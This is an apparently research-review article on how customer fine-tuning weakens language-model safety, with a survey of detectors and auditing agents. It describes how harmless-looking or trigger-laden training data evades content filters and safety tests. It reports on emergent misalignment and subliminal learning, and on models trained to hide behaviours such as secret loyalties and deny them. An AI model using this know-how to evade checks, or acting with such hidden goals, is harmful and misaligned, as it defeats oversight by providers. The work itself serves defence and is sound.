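When a provider uses LoRA, small files of ordinary training data look fairly safe and larger ones much less so, though this varies greatly between models. The training method may matter too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code, maintains a model's safety behaviour.

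Guo and colleagues think the damaged models still recognise harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the models' intermediate layers, the signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Starting the response with an apology cut one damaged model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, though another model still answered 34.9% of the requests. The researchers also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This high figure is limited evidence, because the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next word wherever the damage began.

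### Are particular examples to blame?

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to be the most harmful to safety. A provider could hardly ban formats this common, though it could find and delete a few unusual examples if those caused most of the damage.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning models on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate rose to 52.7% with examples chosen by one ranking method and 66.7% with those chosen by another, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Avoiding the worst examples therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it, at least with these aggressive settings. In one of the six comparisons, the examples ranked as safer did more harm than random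 ones.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that safety training breaks more easily when the customer's data resembles the provider's safety data, because the model has learned to refuse only within a narrow range of text. To test this, they safety-trained Llama-2 base models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to a task, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They measured similarity using the model's internal representations. Then they fine-tuned each model on the task, either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the harmful score after fine-tuning.

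| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 safety examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

The least similar safety data gave the best result of the three selections in every row, with a gap of up to 10.3 points. Some of that gap probably existed before the task training, since the 13B models started at an average across tasks of 10.3% with the least similar data and 16.7% with the most similar. All the safety data together worked better than any selection, so the amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity to the task. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the 7B model trained on openly harmful examples, where the least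 similar safety data did slightly worse than the most similar.

Kim and colleagues' results point the other way. Of their three datasets, the harmless ORCA was the most similar to a public set of safety examples. But they used a different measure, all three similarities were close to zero, and the safety examples were not the ones Meta had used to train Llama. They concluded that similarity alone is unlikely to explain the differences. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) also treat similarity as one factor among several in their theory. A provider could measure how similar each customer's file is to its own safety data, but the evidence so far is too mixed to justify rejecting a file on that basis.

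### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause damage beyond the loss of refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models misbehaved broadly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The test used eight neutral prompts, such as a remark about feeling bored or a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

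Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used GPT-4.1 to rebuild two comparison models from the insecure-code experiment. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same flawed code as the misaligned model, but each request asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned. A filter that read only the responses could not have distinguished the two insecure datasets, because their code was identical. The difference seems to be that the misaligned model learned to give people flawed code they had not asked for.

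Whether this data looks harmless depends partly on who or what checks it. A filter for violence and hate isn't designed to flag a flawed program, though a security engineer might. The same applies to later versions of the experiment, in which other teams produced the effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). Specialist checkers could catch some of this material, but a provider would need one for every subject its customers work in.

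One explanation is that fine-tuning induces broad misalignment more easily than misbehaviour confined to one task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes this argument to Soligo and colleagues. They also found similar patterns of internal activity in separately fine-tuned models, and could use these patterns to suppress the misbehaviour across models. This is consistent with one shared change, but does not establish that the same components cause the misbehaviour each time.

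It is still unclear how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Response length mostly explained why a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. With lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets. They warn that the usual misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Models with similar rates also behaved quite differently across the eight kinds of misbehaviour measured.

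### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues found that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output has nothing to do with the trait. They call this subliminal learning. Nobody could find anything wrong with this training data, whereas an expert could find something wrong with the data in emergent misalignment.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction produced no comparable shift.

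Misalignment could pass to student models in the same way. Students trained on numbers from the misaligned insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral prompts, even though the team had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The rate stayed below 1% for students of the comparison models. It was about 8% when students of the misaligned model trained on correct, filtered solutions to school maths problems instead. Some answers recommended murder. Neither human inspection nor a language-model judge reliably identified the traits in the filtered data.

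A theorem helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and the teacher has moved by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts change with its weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by about

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so that Δ_S·Δ_T = η‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

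The student never moves away from the teacher and normally moves at least slightly closer, whatever the prompts are about. The theorem assumes that the two models share a starting point, and it does not establish how far the student moves. In the experiments, traits did not reliably pass between unrelated models. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because those models share a starting point.

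Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. In one case, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test included the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without it. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. This instability offers little protection to a provider whose service uses LoRA and whose customers keep the same system prompt throughout. They could not explain the GPT results because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models.

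*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an early summary of the work, suggested that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle". This applies to filters that read the text, but tools that use the model itself have had some success. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can reveal the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that recovered hidden traits from preference data, including some that carried over to a different model.

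### Consequences for defenders

Davies, Winsor and colleagues, in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that defences which look for individually harmful examples are also fundamentally limited in their ability to prevent deliberate fine-tuning attacks. Better classifiers can reduce filters' errors on openly harmful text, but they cannot remove this limit.

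Content filters are still worth running, because openly harmful examples add to any damage the ordinary data does. But passing the filter doesn't show that the resulting model is safe, so a provider has to test the model after every fine-tuning job, including jobs from customers it trusts.

Safety tests of a fine-tuned model need to cover more than refusals. The misaligned student models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts only 8% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 8%, ten sampled answers would all look normal about 43% of the time. Cloud and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question. They also recommend tracking where models and training data come from, which a provider can do more easily for its own models than for a customer's training file.

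Judging whether a file is safe from its contents alone is also hard. The same kind of Alpaca data left Llama-3.1-8B slightly safer after 100 examples with LoRA and much less safe after 5,000. A check at upload would have to account for the base model, the training method, the learning rate and the number of epochs, some of which the customer may choose. A job audit examines the dataset and the finished model together, so it doesn't have to predict the outcome from the text alone.

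## Can a detector judge an example by its effect on the model?

Effect-based detectors judge a training example by how it would change the model's safety, and they can catch some of the harmless-looking data that content filters miss. The strongest published results come from GradShield, a detector released in May 2026. In one test, the training file included 100 damaging examples with no openly harmful content, and GradShield cut the attack success rate from 75% to 1%. Gains on ordinary instruction data are much smaller, and researchers have hardly tested these detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work.

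The detectors fall into two families. Representation methods run the model on each example and compare its internal activity with its activity on other text. Influence methods estimate how training on the example would alter the model's safety. Representation methods usually need less compute, but the resemblance they measure is only indirect evidence of how training will change the model.

### Comparing internal representations

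When a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use these lists in a detector called SAFT. Let zᵢ be the list for example i, minus the average over the whole file. SAFT finds the direction v₁ along which the examples differ most (the first singular vector) and gives each example the score

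sᵢ = (zᵢ·v₁)².

It then removes the examples above a threshold, which the researchers set using 100 labelled examples. They expect harmful examples to lie far from the average and so largely determine v₁. That may not hold for a real customer's file. If the file mixed recipes with tax advice, v₁ might separate those two subjects instead.

SAFT is not a very accurate classifier. In a file of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, 900 of them harmful, the best version caught 530 of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged about 450 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate was 41% and its false positive rate 22%, both far higher than a good content filter's.

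Filtering still helped more than these error rates suggest. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 40.9% of test questions after training on the whole file, and to 29.6% after training on the version filtered by SAFT. Removing the same number of examples at random lowered the rate only to 37.5%. When Choi and colleagues removed exactly the 900 examples labelled harmful, the rate was 32.0%, slightly higher than with SAFT. They conclude that some examples labelled harmless also weakened safety and that SAFT removed some of them. The 2.4-point gap is weak evidence for this, though it fits the other findings on ordinary data.

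LARF, a detector that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, uses only the layer that matters most for refusals. To find it, the researchers strengthen or weaken one layer's weights at a time by 10% or 20%, then count how many harmless but sensitive-sounding questions the model refuses. The biggest change came from layer 13 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and from layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. At that layer they average the representations of harmful requests followed by refusals (r_safe) and of the same requests followed by harmful answers (r_unsafe). A training example with representation r then gets the score

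cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Li and colleagues tested whether the score predicts an example's effect by training Llama-3.1-8B on different selections of 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The attack success rate was 3.5% before training. It rose to 18.5% after training on random examples and to 39% after training on the highest-scoring ones, but fell to 0% after training on the lowest-scoring ones. The ranking is therefore informative about safety.

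Deleting the highest-scoring examples helped much less. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and trained three models on the rest. Compared with a random selection, this lowered the attack success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points. The rate fell from 28% to 22% for Llama-3-8B trained on code, but stayed at 14.5% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths. Task performance hardly changed. If each ordinary example does a little damage, the 8,000 that remain can still cause most of it. The researchers accept that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

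Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a related score in *DataShield*. They found that after ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but was more likely to comply, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' account of the damage. DataShield therefore computes a "compliance" direction by subtracting the model's average activity on refusals from its average activity on harmful answers to the same requests. It then ranks training examples by how far they shift the model in that direction.

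Both detectors tend to pick out long answers. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest for Llama-3.1-8B, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with about 276 in a typical 1,000. The selected answers were also about two and a half times as long as average. Long lists may be worse for safety, but a customer who wants a model that writes them would lose much of the relevant training data.

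### Weighting examples against safety data

SEAL, an influence method, learns a weight for every example in the customer's file. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set this up as two nested problems. Let ℓ be the loss, σᵢ(ω) the weight of the customer's example xᵢ, and ω the numbers that determine the weights. For any choice of ω, fine-tuning produces the model

θ*(ω) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; xᵢ).

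SEAL looks for the ω that makes this model fit a separate set of M safe examples as well as possible, by minimising

(1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω); safeⱼ).

Solving this exactly would require fine-tuning the model again for every candidate ω. Instead, SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on the safe examples and the weighted customer data, and the other on the customer data alone. If the first copy predicts an example worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, and SEAL lowers its weight. The provider then keeps a fixed share of the customer data, such as the 80% with the highest weights, and fine-tunes on that.

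To save computation, the experiments mostly left out the second copy. The method then gives an example less weight the worse the first copy predicts it. Text can be hard to predict because it conflicts with safe behaviour or merely because it is unusual, so this shortcut could reduce the weight given to a customer's specialist material.

In the main test, SEAL selected 80% of a mix of 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe examples for training. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to harmful requests with those of a model trained on the full mix. For Llama-3-8B, it preferred the SEAL model's response 69% of the time, against 56% for a model trained on a random 80%. These rates do not measure how often either model still gave harmful answers.

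Part of the benefit can come from training on less data. Training another model, Merlinite-7B, on a random 20% of the file improved safety by 15.2%, compared with 14.5% for the 20% that SEAL selected. SEAL had a clear advantage only when it kept 80% of the file, improving safety by 15.7% to 19.1%, compared with 5.0% for random selection. On a file without harmful examples, Llama-2-7B did slightly worse on harmful requests with SEAL than with random selection.

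SEAL is also slow. Ordinary fine-tuning of Merlinite-7B took 16 hours. With SEAL, training the selector took 14 or 20 hours, depending on which smaller model was used, and fine-tuning on the selected 80% of the data took another 13. Shen and colleagues point out that the selection can be reused for later training on the same dataset, but this helps a developer with one large dataset more than a service that receives a new file with every job. On Alpaca, Li and colleagues measured six hours on eight processors for SEAL and half an hour on one processor for LARF.

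### Deriving GradShield's score

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start from a direct definition of harm. Suppose a provider could train the model with and without an example x and compare the results. If S(θ) is a safety score that is higher for safer models, the harm done by x is

H*(x) = E[S(θ trained without x)] − E[S(θ trained with x)],

where E averages over chance factors such as the order of the examples. A positive value means the model would be safer without x. Measuring it directly for a file of 1,100 examples would take more than 1,100 training runs.

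A short calculation avoids this. Write u(x) for the gradient of the loss on x, after any adjustment by the training algorithm. With learning rate η, training on x changes the weights from θ to θ − ηu(x). For a small step, the safety score changes to

S(θ − ηu(x)) ≈ S(θ) − η u(x)·∇S(θ),

where ∇S(θ), the safety gradient, points in the direction in which safety increases fastest. The step therefore costs about η u(x)·∇S(θ) in safety. Leaving out x would also slightly alter every later update, because those updates would start from different weights. Each such change affects the score by an amount of order η², so over n updates

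H*(x) = η E[u(x)·∇S(θ)] + O(nη²).

The factor η is the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking. GradShield drops it and uses the original model's weights θ₀ throughout, which gives the practical score

H(x) = u(x)·∇S(θ₀).

A model with only two weights shows how the signs work. If u(x) = (0.6, −0.2) and the safety gradient is (0.5, 0.1), then

H(x) = 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.28.

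The score is positive, so training on x reduces safety. With η = 0.01, the weights move by (−0.006, 0.002), and the safety score falls by about 0.0028. An example with u(x) = (−0.2, 0.3) would have a score of −0.07, so training on it would make the model slightly safer.

H(x) is, apart from a constant factor, the shift dᵢ that the previous section added up over a file, with v as the direction in which S falls fastest. Like that sum, it is an approximation, and its error relative to the main term grows with nη. The estimate is therefore least reliable for long jobs with high learning rates, which are also among the most likely to damage safety.

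GradShield gives the model a harmful request and defines S as the model's raw score for "I" as the first word of the response, minus its raw score for "Sure". "I" usually begins a refusal, such as "I cannot". An attack success rate cannot serve as S because it has no usable gradient. In three models, "I" became less likely as the first word and "Sure" more likely as harmful fine-tuning progressed. One test request seems to be enough, since scores based on a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

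### Choosing what to remove

A provider does not know in advance how many damaging examples a file contains, so GradShield searches for a threshold:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole file and test its safety. If it passes, release it without filtering.
2. If it fails, calculate H(x) for every example and look at how the scores are distributed. If two overlapping bell curves fit them much better than one, put the threshold at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, put it two standard deviations above the mean.
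3. Remove the examples above the threshold, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and test both safety and task performance.
4. Lower the threshold if safety fails and raise it if task performance fails. Reject the job if no threshold works within a set number of attempts.

In the previous section's invented file, refusals collapsed at a total shift of 50. If GradShield measured every shift perfectly, the two-standard-deviation rule would remove about 230 examples and reduce the total from about 100 to about 44, below that threshold. With realistic measurement errors, the first attempt at filtering could easily fail.

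### How GradShield compares with other defences

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 1,000 chat summaries and 100 harmful examples. They used three kinds of harmful data: explicit answers to dangerous requests, milder toxic conversations, and "identity-shift" data from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which contains nothing openly harmful. The table gives attack success rates for the detectors and three other defences. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to the training data, BackdoorAlign adds 11 with a special prefix, and Safe LoRA edits the weights after training.

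| Defence | Explicit harmful data | Milder toxic data | Identity-shift data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not reported |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard did far better than OpenAI's filter on explicit data but worse on identity-shift data, so a provider that chose between them using explicit examples would have picked the filter that did worse on the subtler attack. The identity-shift result is less certain because the figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 25 points for Llama Guard and 14 for OpenAI's filter. GradShield's standard deviation was under one point.

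GradShield was the only defence that kept the attack success rate below 10% in all three columns, though SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign did better on the milder data. A response counted as a successful attack if it contained no standard refusal phrase. Each model answered only 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4.1's ratings of the responses support the main result. On explicit data, the average harmfulness was 1.04 out of 5 with GradShield and 4.96 without any defence.

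SEAL failed on explicit data despite the gains reported in its own paper, but the two experiments differ greatly. Shen and colleagues used about 112,000 training examples and measured preferences between responses, while GradShield used 1,100 examples and counted refusals. SEAL may need more data to learn useful weights, though neither paper tests this.

GradShield did not noticeably reduce the quality of the chat summaries. Hu and colleagues also replaced the summaries with news classification, school maths and two sets of science questions. The attack success rate in these tests was 96% to 99% without a defence and 0% to 5% with GradShield. Compared with no defence, accuracy with GradShield was two or three points lower on the science questions and four points higher on maths. Three other models, with 3 to 7 billion weights, gave similar safety results.

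Hu and colleagues kept the file at 1,000 examples and varied the share that were harmful. The detector performed worse when harmful examples made up most of the file.

| Harmful share | No defence | After one search | After two searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

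When 90% of the examples were harmful, the first search had almost no effect, presumably because harmful examples dominated the distribution from which GradShield chose its threshold. The second search reduced the rate to 25%, still far above the 4% measured before fine-tuning. GradShield's procedure allows for rejecting such a file entirely, which makes more sense than trying to keep the harmless tenth.

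Calculating the scores takes about as long as one epoch of training. Hu and colleagues describe this as a 25% overhead for a typical four-epoch job, but that figure leaves out the repeated training. A job that fails its first safety test needs four epochs on the full file, the equivalent of one for scoring, and up to four more on the filtered file, for a total of about nine instead of four. A second search brings the total to about 13. A job that passes its first test needs no extra computation beyond the test itself, which OpenAI and Microsoft already run. The average overhead therefore depends on how many honest customers' jobs fail.

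### Screening a million examples

Gradients are expensive to store as well as to calculate, since each one has as many numbers as the weights it covers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, a paper from October, reduce this cost with a method called SimpleLoRIF. It calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the model and compresses each layer's gradient into two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity between a training example and an unsafe response, with lists u′ and v′, is the sum over layers of

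(u·u′)(v·v′).

A high value means training on the example would push the weights in much the same direction as training on the unsafe response. The researchers used a very small model to do the calculations, and processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

They first tested whether SimpleLoRIF could recognise the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their similarity to harmful answers from a misaligned model. The best result was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.865, which means a randomly chosen insecure example would score higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

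With an AUC of 0.865, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the secure code would catch about 47% of the insecure code, assuming the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. That AUC also came from a Mistral model that had already become misaligned. Before the insecure-code training, the same model gave an AUC of 0.431, slightly worse than guessing. For a Qwen model, the AUC was 0.604 after that training and 0.552 before. SimpleLoRIF could therefore help a provider trace the cause of misalignment the provider has already found, but these results give little reason to expect the method to catch harmful data at upload.

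For the more general loss of safety, screening in advance worked better. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. They trained four models on the remainder and attacked them with GCG, an automated technique for getting around refusals. The table shows the attack success rates for this method, for removing 20% at random, and for removing 20% by the ratings of a language-model judge that read the text.

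| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Language-model judge | SimpleLoRIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

SimpleLoRIF gave the lowest rate every time, even though the model that calculated the gradients had only 0.6 billion weights and differed from all four trained models. A provider might therefore be able to screen files with little compute by using a small model. Scores on general knowledge, maths, code and medicine stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. But at least 30% of the attacks still succeeded against each of the three smallest models. A second attack, spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded 36% to 40% of the time against three of the models and 43% against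 Olmo.

Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues think that beyond a certain point a filter starts to delete data that supports safety. It probably deletes some of that data before then too. At the 20% setting, SimpleLoRIF removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak, one of Tulu 3's safety datasets, including at least one plain refusal of a criminal request.

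SimpleLoRIF's choices also differ from LARF's. LARF mostly picked out long, point-by-point answers, whereas in six of 11 large subsets, the examples SimpleLoRIF removed were clearly shorter than those it kept. SimpleLoRIF more often removed simple coding tasks, arithmetic told as a story, and attempts to run code that ended in an error. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress these are only correlations. The two methods used different datasets and models, so both could be right. Still, their results do not yet support a general description that a provider could give its customers of data that looks harmless but is dangerous.

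### Hidden triggers, larger models and informed attackers

GradShield assumes that the provider has a reliable safety test, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude hidden triggers and encoded data, which can get past such a test. This is a serious limit because a model that passes the first test goes to the customer without any filtering. Scoring every file would not solve the problem, because the score measures how an example affects the response to an ordinary harmful request. An example that affects only requests containing a trigger may therefore look harmless. Emergent misalignment is similarly difficult to detect, since a model can keep refusing harmful requests while giving alarming answers to neutral ones.

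Better tracing is possible once someone has seen the misbehaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bad response and looks for the training examples that led to it. Its method, RepT, combines the model's representation of the prompt with the gradient of that representation at the start of the response. In a test with 250 harmful examples hidden among 4,750 ordinary ones, 97% to 99% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were harmful, depending on the model. The best competing method, which used gradients of the weights, scored 24% to 29%. RepT did even better on examples containing a hidden trigger. But it needs an example of the bad behaviour, so it can trace a hidden trigger only after someone has set it off.

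The same paper reports that short responses tend to produce larger weight gradients, which can distort rankings based on a dot product. GradShield uses a dot product, so it could have this bias, although its results suggest that this was not a major problem on the data tested. Its scores also depend on the model used to calculate them. When Hu and colleagues used a model already trained on harmful data, GradShield stopped separating harmful examples from harmless ones. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model in several rounds would have to keep scoring with the original model, and those scores would become less accurate as each round made the customer's model more different from the original.

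Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion weights. RepT also worked on a 70-billion-weight Llama-2, and Reddy and colleagues studied insecure code with models of 24 and 32 billion weights. There is no comparable test of GradShield or LARF on the large commercial models that providers fine-tune for customers. Detection may not be easier on larger models. On Qwen coding models not trained on insecure code, SimpleLoRIF's AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

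Tests against attackers who know the detector are even rarer. In one narrow check, Hu and colleagues changed the opening words of the harmful answers, and the attack success rate was 7% with GradShield and 100% without it. The main evaluations of SAFT, SEAL, LARF and SimpleLoRIF use existing public datasets instead of data designed to defeat them, so their error rates apply to people who are not trying to avoid detection. An attacker who got past GradShield's scoring would still have to produce a model that passed the safety test, so the quality of that test matters at least as much as the accuracy of the score.

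## Can auditing a whole fine-tuning job catch what screening single examples misses?

Because a job audit covers the finished model as well as the data, it can catch attacks in which no single example looks harmful. In the best-known test, an auditing agent detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false positive rate of about 1%, while a standard safety benchmark on its own detected 19.4%. But nearly all of a provider's customers are honest, so even at a 1% false positive rate, most flagged jobs would be harmless. Several 2026 methods instead look for signs of harmful training in the model's weights or internal activity. Some need little compute and are accurate on openly harmful training, but their results on hidden triggers are mixed.

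### How the auditing agent works

Egler, Schulman and Carlini introduced the agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* in October 2025. It is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job. It has six tools:

- reading training examples one at a time
- getting a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model, which reads it in blocks of 100 examples and copies out anything suspicious
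- putting the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning
- running a safety benchmark, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023
- running that benchmark with altered prompts, for example with a system prompt from the training data
- writing and running short programs.

The agent uses the tools in any order, usually for about 20 turns. It then writes a report and scores the job's risk from 0 (no risk) to 10 (severe and systematic safety failures). The provider picks a threshold and treats any job with a score at or above it as harmful.

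Reading the data first helps the agent decide how to test the model. In one audit, the agent found a hidden trigger in the training data and added it to benchmark requests. The model gave harmful responses to 40% of the requests with the trigger and 6% of those without it. On the ordinary benchmark alone, the model would have looked about as safe as it was before fine-tuning.

The test covered eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. The harmful jobs included hidden triggers, encoded text, system prompts that switch off refusals, a small amount of bad data in a large harmless file, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. The harmless jobs used two general instruction datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), protein sequences linked to diseases, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code requested for teaching. The researchers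 trained every model through OpenAI's service and audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set.

### What the agent caught

The table gives the share of harmful audits that reached the threshold, with the threshold set for three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
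| Questions to the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, altered benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, altered benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

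The first row is closest to current practice, since OpenAI and Microsoft both test fine-tuned models before release, though they use their own tests. Giving the agent the data and also letting it question the models nearly doubled detection at the 1% rate, from 19.4% to 35.6%.

More tools did not always help. Adding the summary to the altered benchmark cut detection at the 1% rate from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding the ability to run programs raised it to 56.2%. Running programs is unlikely to have made the agent 13 times better. At the 5% rate the same two sets of tools did almost equally well, so the large changes at lower rates probably come from a few harmless audits with very high scores.

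With all tools, the agent's detection rate at zero false positives depended heavily on one harmless audit. At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 harmless ones. A threshold of 10 removes that false positive but catches only ten harmful audits (6.2%). If the harmless audit had scored 8 instead of 9, the agent would have caught the same 90 harmful audits with no false positives.

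Pooling audits made the result more reliable. A lead agent receives the conclusions of ten separate audits, can read their full transcripts, and investigates further before giving its own score. When it could only inspect the data and question the models, it caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit using the same tools. A single agent can fixate on a few odd examples, and the lead agent can notice this by comparing that audit with the other nine.

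The 56.2% detection rate is an average over eight attacks that real attackers would not use equally often. The agent caught each attack at least some of the time, but it was least successful with subliminal learning, where the data gives no hint of what is wrong. When it did flag that job, it often did so for a doubtful reason, such as treating the instruction to reply only with numbers as suspicious. If attackers shifted towards the methods the agent detects least often, its detection rate would fall even if the agent stayed the same.

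A newer model might do better as the auditor. Egler and colleagues credit part of the success on encoded text to Claude Sonnet 4's ability to learn a code from a few examples, which earlier models lacked. But a more capable model can be a worse choice if its safeguards make it refuse to work with some of the material an auditor has to examine, which is why they avoided Claude Opus 4. OpenAI is closing the service they used, so there is little time left to repeat the experiment on it.

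Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also found in *AuditBench* that extra tools can make an agent worse at auditing. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The rate rose to 58.0% when the agent had a tool that used a second model to generate many varied prompts, but fell to 22.3% with a tool that altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, could not separate from noise, or failed to turn into the right hypothesis.

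Every model in that benchmark had something for the agent to find, so the benchmark does not measure a false positive rate. The agent also had no access to the training data, which a fine-tuning provider always has.

### How certain is the 1%?

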